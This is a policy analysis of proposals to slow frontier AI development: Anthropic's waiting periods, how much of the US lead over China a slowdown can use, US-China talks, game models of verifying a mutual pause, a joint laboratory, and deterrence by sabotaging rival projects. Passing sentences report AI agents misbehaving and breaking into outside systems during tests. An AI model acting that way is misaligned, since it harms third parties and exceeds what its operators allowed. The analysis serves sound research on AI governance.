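Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. During that time it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Amodei says the pretraining delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems. The count reveals little about how serious the problems were, but it suggests that a developer can make some use of a few extra weeks. Anthropic describes these steps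 as experiments, so it could reverse them.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of applying a waiting period to every improved model from January 2027. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

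The six-week postponement has a much smaller effect, only two or three days in the model, because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. The effect of a waiting period adds up because it applies to each new AI model. All of these estimates are medians of wide ranges.

### Slowing only as far as the lead allows

As Bauschard describes Amodei's September essay, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed further, China could overtake them. Many people who welcomed Amodei's proposal may not agree with this condition.

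This approach accepts premise 1, that whoever leads in AI gains a decisive and lasting advantage. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. In November he rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also acknowledges that China is close behind, with American companies rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

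Yet he denies that a close rival leaves only two options. Racing uses none of the lead for safety, and a long enough halt would use all of it, but a government can choose any speed in between. He also wants to slow the rival. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies’ remote use of chips. If those controls lengthened the lead, American companies would have more time for safety work.

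To apply the condition, a government must know how large the lead is. Bauschard asks what kind of lead Amodei means, since one country might have the best model while the other has AI working in more factories and schools. The lead might allow a few months of delay if it is measured in months of model capability, much more if it is measured in compute, and none if it is measured in factory robots. Bauschard also doubts that a small advantage in models would bring military domination, which would also depend on factories, energy and supply chains. If he is right, the United States could safely slow down more than Amodei's condition permits.

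A prudent government also could not use the whole lead, because it would need time to notice that China was catching up and to get American companies moving at full speed again. If that took three months, it could use only five months of an eight-month lead.

### Whether slowing the leader slows the follower

The AI Futures Project gives several answers to the concern that domestic pacing would let China win. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe. Even if it did not, American experience with the rules would help with any later agreement between the two governments. The United States could also speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

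Its most important answer is that China would slow down too. Chinese companies learn from American ones through distillation and by copying or stealing their methods. If American progress stopped, they would soon have nothing new to copy. Westover compares this to a cyclist or driver drafting behind a leader, and thinks this dependence makes the American lead larger than it looks.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let L be the lead in months, p the length of an American pause, and k the share of its speed that China loses when America stops. In p months, China advances by (1 − k)p months at its normal pace, so

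lead left = L − (1 − k)p.

With a lead of eight months, a six-month pause and k at 0.5, China gains three months and America stays five months ahead. If China copied nothing (k = 0), it would gain six months and America's lead would fall to two. If k were 1, China would stop when America did and the lead would not shrink. The longest pause America could take without falling behind is L/(1 − k), or 16 months in this example. The same formula works for a partial slowdown if p is the total progress lost, so working at 70 percent of normal speed for 20 months counts as a six-month pause.

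Nobody has measured k directly, but the AI Futures Project's estimates imply a range. The group puts America's lead in capability at about four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. If L/(1 − k) is therefore about 12 months, k is about two thirds for a four-month lead and one third for an eight-month lead.

The table applies these values to some of the proposals.

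| American slowdown | Lead left: 4 months at the start, k = 2/3 | Lead left: 8 months at the start, k = 1/3 | Lead left: 8 months at the start, no copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day waits (about 1 month's delay) | 3.7 months | 7.3 months | 7 months |
| 60 to 90-day waits (up to 5 months) | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 3 months |
| Six-month pause | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 15 percent cap on research compute (about 12 months) | none | none | China leads by 4 months |

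By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, the cap that Larsen and Dean propose would use up the whole American lead. They say a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up something more durable. Even without copying, the waiting periods would leave the United States ahead if it started with an eight-month lead, but with a four-month lead the longer waits could put China a month in front.

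The evidence for this range of k is thin, because it rests on a forecasting group's judgement of what would happen in a halt that has never taken place. Chinese companies certainly copy. The three that Anthropic accused of distilling its models presumably thought the effort worthwhile, and DeepSeek was quick to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model. But we can't tell from either example how fast they would have moved on their own. Chinese researchers have also learned to get more from fewer chips, as Jin and colleagues found, and they would keep that skill if America paused.

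The formula also treats k as constant, which is probably wrong. When a leader stops, a follower several months behind can keep copying the leader's existing models, and slows only as it runs out of things to copy. For a short pause, k would therefore be lower than its average over a full year, and the lead would shrink faster at first than the table shows. A company could limit the copying by keeping its newest model private, but spies might still steal it.

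A pause could increase America's average lead if companies used it to improve security. Suppose America has an eight-month lead and China has a 50 percent chance of stealing the best American model, which would wipe the lead out. The average lead is then four months. With k at 0.5, a six-month pause would shorten the lead by three months, to five. If American companies used the pause to cut the chance of theft below 20 percent, their average lead would still be larger than if they had raced. These probabilities are only for illustration. The AI Futures Project makes the same point without numbers, arguing that a company with weak security may be racing to build superhuman AI for China as well as for itself.

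### Whether a compute advantage makes pacing affordable

Parrack's defense of pacing does not rely on copying. Parrack argues that America's lead of a few months in models matters less than its advantage of about nine to one in compute. Parrack defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, so chips freed from research would still be put to good use.

Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when their models are equally good. The American company could cut its research compute to about 29 percent of its current level and still match the Chinese company, or keep twice as much research compute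 as its competitor and slowly pull further ahead.

Some proposals would go further than that. In Larsen and Dean's example, a 15 percent cap cuts the share of compute used for capability research from 64 percent to 15 percent. If the Chinese company kept using 64 percent of its smaller total, the American company would have about 82 percent as much research compute as its rival and progress about 90 percent as fast, so it would slowly lose ground.

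Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If the two countries' models were equally good, America could still deploy about nine times as many AI workers, including AI that defends against cyberattacks. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and an American company matched it, America would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. If four American companies each matched it, the ratio would still be about 14.

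Racing also causes setbacks, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace might turn out no slower. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Slower work would not have prevented all of these setbacks, and nobody knows how many it would have. But a 14-day wait sets a company back less than a cancelled release does.

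Parrack raises three objections to the argument from compute. One is that China might pool its compute when American companies cannot. This would narrow the gap between the largest projects, but any American company with more than a ninth of US compute would still have more than all of China. American companies could also pool some of their compute if the government allowed it.

A more serious problem is that export controls might fail while America was slowing down. If the national compute ratio fell from 9:1 to 4:1, and the gap between leading companies shrank in proportion, the American company would have only about 1.6 times its competitor's compute and do research about 1.25 times as fast, so it could spare much less for safety. Selling China large numbers of chips or failing to stop smuggling would therefore make pacing harder.

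The United States might also misjudge its lead and fall behind. Parrack's estimate of research speed suggests that it could recover. At 1.9 times China's speed, an American company two months behind would catch up in a little over two months. But the estimate assumes that both sides' models are equally good at research. If recursive self-improvement were well under way, China's better models would speed up its own work, and the American advantage in chips might not be enough. The argument that the United States can safely slow down is thus weakest in the situation that believers in the strong form of premise 1 fear most. A government that took this danger seriously could still slow down, but it would have to keep more of its lead in reserve.

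### Objections from both directions

Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan endangers both ways to win the AI race. One is to reach superintelligence first, and the other is to publish the open model that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open models, with three billion downloads of the Qwen model in six months. Amodei wants developers to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

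Leavy is right about that conflict, but it exists for any open model dangerous enough to need withdrawing, whether or not China is competing. Amodei's November principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so American developers could still publish less advanced models, which are often good enough for the customers Leavy has in mind. A slowdown lets China reach superintelligence first only if it lasts longer than the lead, which Amodei's condition forbids. An opponent can fairly reply that nobody knows the size of the lead well enough to stay within it.

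Other critics distrust the person making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them, and that he was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks admit supervisors under a legal requirement backed by severe penalties. He argues that evaluators who are invited by a company and earn much less than its engineers will either want jobs there or be unable to keep up. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

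Karpf wrote this in September. The November principles would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government stop a training run. This addresses much of his objection to voluntary monitoring, but not his complaint that the industry is designing its own regulation. Until Congress acts, METR works inside Anthropic on terms that Anthropic can change.

People who think AI could kill everyone consider the plan far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if we are six generations of models away from losing control, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay the disaster by 84 days. Even 84 days is an overestimate, since Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the waits of 60 to 90 days it recommends unless its competitors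 do the same.

Anthropic has a reason to hesitate, because a company that slows alone may lose its place to a less careful one. In Gan's model, having one careful company out of three reduced the risk, but most of it remained. But this is the two-option argument with OpenAI in place of China, and Amodei does not accept that argument as an excuse for countries to race.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposed rules and agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he rejects the belief behind the rules that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which he thinks Amodei asserts without argument. Lifland likewise thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, a domestic slowdown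 could at best provide time to reach an international agreement.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues against a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep open. Under that plan, careful companies go as fast as they can to build dangerous AI well before anyone else, then use the lead time to make it safe. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as racing for national dominance, since under both plans the people who consider themselves the good side should accelerate now.

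His objection applies less to a company that uses a lead it already has to slow down. Amodei denies that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds a dangerous version. But Anthropic got its lead by competing hard, and outsiders can tell the two strategies apart only by whether the company slows down. A six-week postponement and a 14-day wait are weak evidence that it does.

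### Where legislation stands

No American law yet requires a company to slow down. Parekh reports in a second post on Amodei's essay that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for January 2027, when their party takes control of Congress. Some senators also want a special committee on AI. The negotiators who in September drafted a bill to let the federal government block unsafe models had already accepted part of Amodei's second principle, but the power to block a release does not itself limit the pace of research.

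Parekh thinks that combining the power to stop training runs with capability thresholds would come close to requiring a licence to train a frontier model. He considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay and the one that received the least attention. Unlike a compute cap, it would not directly reduce demand for chips, so Nvidia may find it easier to accept.

Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, which puts him at odds with the administration's attempts to override state laws. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and he supports three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, that would tighten export controls. Tighter controls would help protect the lead that his other proposals would reduce.

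OpenAI agrees with the aim but not the method. Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had paused training its most capable models. But its essay proposes no waiting period and gives the government no part in enforcing the limits. A bill that did either would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and Trump thinks companies should police themselves.

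## Slowing together through agreement, verification and deterrence

A country that slows down alone has to speed up again when its lead runs out. If its rival slowed down too, neither would fall behind, and the slowdown could last for years. Premise 4 of the two-option argument, that China will not slow down by itself and that no agreement can bind it, rules this out. But governments that distrust each other can keep an agreement if each would catch the other cheating in time to respond.

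### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 September 2026, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country warn the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. The next session of the dialogue was due by November. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement,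 *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still called it artificial intelligence.

The day after the visit ended, Trump argued against working with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September, after meeting the heads of the AI companies, he rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on safety (Gillund, *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

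Trump's position is more consistent than it sounds. A warning channel would not slow the United States down and gives away little technology, so a president who wants to keep the lead can accept it and still refuse anything more. But the talks have hardly tested premise 4, because Washington has not offered to slow down if China does, so Beijing has not had to accept or refuse.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that American companies still had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

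The dialogue may have held a separate session in November, but neither government seems to have announced any results. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

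The channel could still be useful. American AI agents have already broken into outside systems during tests. If one broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. Bessent wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A quick call could do that even if the two countries agreed on nothing else.

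### How the debate looks from Beijing

Chinese officials talk about loss of control more readily than Trump does. In Shenzhen, Xi said China and the United States should coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). According to the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

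A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives more detail about what Beijing might want. The financial news site Wallstreetcn republished it as 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue in November will discuss"). People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short in September and that both sides planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary suggests three:

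- The two countries should agree on how to classify AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- They should settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one of them fails to report.
- China should take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries should be heard.

The second item asks for more than Washington has offered in public, because it would attach consequences to not reporting. The commentary argues that without reports nobody can build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could start cooperating with China while the federal government moves slowly. The commentary shows that loss of control over AI is an acceptable subject in Chinese official media, but it doesn't commit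 China to anything, and an account linked to the Chinese state has reasons to make Beijing sound reasonable.

Beijing is much less friendly to American proposals for a slowdown, and has called Amodei's September plan a Cold War script. Amodei would slow American companies only as far as their lead allowed, while denying chips to China. Bessent wants the United States to win the race outright. Both positions end with China in second place, so a Chinese official could reasonably see them as two forms of containment, even though American commentators treat them as opposites. A proposal for a mutual slowdown would have to offer China something better than permanent second place.

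### Whether China is racing toward superintelligence

Most of the evidence suggests that China is not already sprinting toward superintelligence. If it were, a mutual slowdown would be much harder to arrange. Beijing has kept out chips that would speed up its best models and delayed its own companies' chatbots, and CNAS found that the goal of AGI guides Chinese AI work less than Silicon Valley's. Even Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind".

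Judging by this evidence of the government's priorities, China probably isn't racing toward superintelligence now. Chinese companies could still stay close to the frontier without a national plan to pass it, because they copy American models quickly and rent American chips abroad. A government content to follow could also change its mind once it saw AI improving itself in American laboratories, so an agreement might be easier to reach before China starts racing than afterwards.

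### How inspectors could check a slowdown

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by Larsen and colleagues, describes an agreement that would depend heavily on it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited clusters of chips, and researchers work in the open.

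Chips are the easiest part of an agreement to check. Only a few factories make the best ones, so inspectors can compare production and sales records with the chips they find in data centres. Devices that report a chip's location would help. Smuggling makes this harder because no accurate record shows that China owns the smuggled chips.

Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they draw as much electricity as a town and give off heat that satellites can detect. But they look much the same from outside whether they are training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors would therefore need to see records of what the chips were doing, like the job logs that Larsen and Dean propose for American companies, or to have evaluators working inside the laboratories.

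Cheating might show up as missing chips, unexplained electricity use, or computing jobs that do not match the records. A model might also improve faster than its declared compute could explain, or an employee might report the project. Better research methods are the hardest to monitor, because a small team can work on them with few chips.

Enforcing an agreement takes more than finding violations. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) points out that American officials assessing the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating matters, and responding in time. Inspections can also expose secrets that a country has good reasons to protect. A complete list of a country's data centres would help an inspector, but also anyone planning to bomb them. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control agreements to this problem.

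### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

The same paper asks how long two countries would have to respond to a secret breach, and how that time changes during a pause. It uses a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. The more it lags, the more it has to learn, so its speed is

a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning. When the leader halts, G shrinks and so does the help the follower gets from it. If a is constant, the follower catches up after

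T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Gan chose values that make T 12 months when the lead is six months, to match the AI Futures Project's judgement. That implies about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. The share would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

In this model, the follower's cooperation reduces the risk only slightly in the first year of a pause. If neither country slows down, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, and if both pause it falls to 27 percent. But a leader that pauses alone for longer than 12 months loses its lead, while a mutual pause can continue. After 24 months of mutual pause, the chance is 7 percent, provided that the first country to finish can protect everyone from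 the other's AI. If it can't, the chance is 79 percent, because the follower still has to go through the dangerous period.

Some domestic rules may even increase global risk if the follower keeps racing. In the model, a ceiling on monthly risk cuts the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. Making companies do research with older AI models raises the global risk to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous point. A rule that fixes capability research at 5 percent of compute and safety research at 25 percent lowers the global risk to 41 percent. These figures rest on an invented scenario, but they suggest that choosing domestic rules without considering what China will do is risky.

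In a mutual pause the capability gap stays the same, but each country keeps adding chips, so a follower that starts cheating later would catch up faster. Gan calls this the agreement's clock. If compute doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year, as Gan assumes, a follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, and one that waited two years would need less than six months.

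The agreement fails if a country expects to gain by cheating. Suppose each country values a mutual pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1. If one country cheats undetected, it receives 3.2 and the country that kept to the pause receives 0.6. If the victim finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both receive the race value of 1. A cheater caught with probability q therefore expects q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2. This falls to 2.5, the value of the pause, when q reaches about 32 percent, so inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it.

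But inspections cost money, and neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. As the time available to catch a cheater shrinks, inspections must be faster, which makes them more expensive.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection time that deters it | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections (a race is worth 1) |
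| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the burden of inspections outweighs the benefits of the agreement, and both countries would rather race. This timing depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
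| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never holds |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never holds |

Halving the cost of inspections is enough to protect almost all of a three-year pause, since after month 31.8 too little time remains for cheating to succeed. Plan A's pause would last five years. An agreement might keep the catch-up time from shrinking by limiting how many chips each country has as well as how it uses them, because in this model that time shrinks only when research capacity grows. Both countries would then have fewer chips for serving customers, which would make the pause more expensive.

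The average detection time of 31 months in the first table (second column from the right) is enough only to make cheating unprofitable on average. A follower that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. To cut this to 10 percent at the start of the pause, a government would need to detect cheating in about five months on average. By Gan's figures, that would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement, so inspections would have to become about 70 percent cheaper.

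The game also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive, which is a version of premise 1. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader but then slows down, because it has nobody left to learn from. The leader restarts when the three-year pause ends and still finishes first, so cheating wouldn't be decisive if only finishing first matters. People who doubt the strong form of premise 1 should therefore find an agreement easier to trust.

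The dates also depend on the values of the outcomes, which Gan had to choose because no evidence settles them. If racing carries the scenario's 80 percent risk, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart the race. Its threat to restart would therefore deter nobody until about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk from racing is much lower, avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. The general finding that more chips mean less time to respond is much more reliable than any of the dates.

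Premise 4 is that no agreement can bind the rival, but Gan's result supports the view that one can for a limited time, if inspections are cheap enough and start early enough. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could detect a secret AI project as quickly as the example requires.

### Whether chip controls help to get a deal

People who want an agreement disagree about whether export controls make one more likely. Anthropic holds that a large American lead in compute would help safety talks. One reason to agree is that a country that expects to lose a race has good reason to prefer a deal that stops it.

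Gan's model gives this view some support, since an agreement lasts longer if the follower needs longer to catch up. In the model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving what the follower learns from the leader lengthens it to almost 15 months. Better protection against theft and copying may therefore do more than chip controls to make an agreement enforceable, and it would give Beijing less reason to object.

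But a weak rival also has less to gain from a deal that keeps it weak. In Gan's basic example, each country has an equal chance of ending up in control if they race, and the agreement preserves that balance. If the leader's chance rises to 60 percent, the agreement holds only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less by cooperating and more by cheating. Anthropic's argument assumes that China will accept whatever terms it can get, but a deal it accepted from weakness might not last once it saw a chance to cheat.

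Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether the controls give Washington much leverage. Smugglers reportedly send chips through other countries, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have found ways to build good models with less compute. The article also argues that the race increasingly depends on who spreads AI through the economy fastest, which does not always require the largest models or the best chips. It recommends that America and its allies combine several controls, including limits on training compute and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, but does not suggest giving up the chip controls.

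The article may understate how much the controls still limit the amount of AI China can run, but American policy has been too erratic for bargaining either way. In 2026 Washington relaxed the controls, left them out of the September talks, and tightened them again just before the Shenzhen summit. Officials can trade away a restriction only if the other side believes that keeping its part of the bargain will end the restriction. Beijing has also turned away most of the H200s it could already buy, so offering more would do little to persuade it. Access to better chips, or to rented ones abroad, might tempt it more.

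Triolo worries that the controls obstruct cooperation, an effect that is harder to measure. The controls make any American proposal for a slowdown look like a way to keep China behind. They have not stopped the talks, but it is unclear whether China would let American inspectors into its data centres under those conditions.

### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes ending the AI race instead of policing it. It argues that AI disarmament is a "nonstarter" because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools. But unlike missiles, AI models are computer code, so the leading country can share its model at almost no cost, and a rival that has the same model is no longer behind.

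A promise to share would not be credible on its own, because a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and fund the merged laboratory well enough to keep it ahead of all others. It would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the compute for running the model roughly equally, because a country that could run only a fraction as many copies would still be at a disadvantage. With no one to race against, the laboratory could take more time over safety.

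The proposal addresses the fear of coming second better than a pause does, because it offers China equality. An American government would probably refuse it for the same reason, since the United States would have to give up most of its advantage in compute. Trump's objection to opening up the technology would also fully apply.

Equal countries would still need inspections, because either could take the joint AI model and secretly improve it. In Gan's model, two equal countries are the hardest case to monitor, since a cheater is ahead from the first day. If a six-month lead is decisive, an agreement between equals never holds at the basic cost of inspections. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, the agreement holds for about a year. A joint laboratory would make cheating less tempting, because each country would already have the best AI model, but both would still need to know that no better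 one existed elsewhere.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence might restrain a rival that would never sign an agreement. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's power supply or computers, and eventually bomb it. A government that expected this would have little reason to try.

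Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already largely in this position, because AI projects are easy to damage and rivals have strong reasons to damage them. To make it more stable, they propose that governments spell out which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. This approach assumes that coming second could be disastrous, but uses that fear as a reason for restraint. It also lets the country that is behind slow down the one that is ahead.

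Sabotage requires no trust, but a government has to know when its rival is getting close to superintelligence. The most important signs might be an improvement in methods or an unreleased model inside one company. These are easier to miss than a nuclear explosion, the sign that nuclear deterrence relies on. If the government acts too early, it may attack an ordinary commercial project. If it waits for certainty, recursive self-improvement may leave it no time, and the rival may already have copied the finished model to places that no attack would reach.

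Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas sabotage would strike a country that had not yet attacked anyone, based on a guess about its software. The victim might strike back at the attacker's data centres or other targets. Goldstein and Salib note that experts disagree sharply about whether a country could disable a rival's AI by force without causing a full-scale war. The risk probably depends largely on the method. Corrupting a training run might look like a technical failure, and governments have tolerated a good deal of hacking, but bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war.

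The strategy also conflicts with other precautions. Better security at American laboratories would protect the US lead and keep dangerous models from criminals, but it would also make it harder for China to monitor or interfere with their work. If China relied on sabotage to feel safe, it might find a well-guarded American project more alarming than a badly guarded one. Each successful attack would also delay the victim by only some months, because it could repair the damage and hide its next attempt more carefully.

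Sabotage looks more useful as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement for one. In Gan's game, a government can respond to cheating only by restarting the race, and that threat is not credible when racing is very dangerous. The threat of a limited cyberattack on the cheater's secret project might be more credible. Inspections would make either government less likely to attack because of a false alarm.
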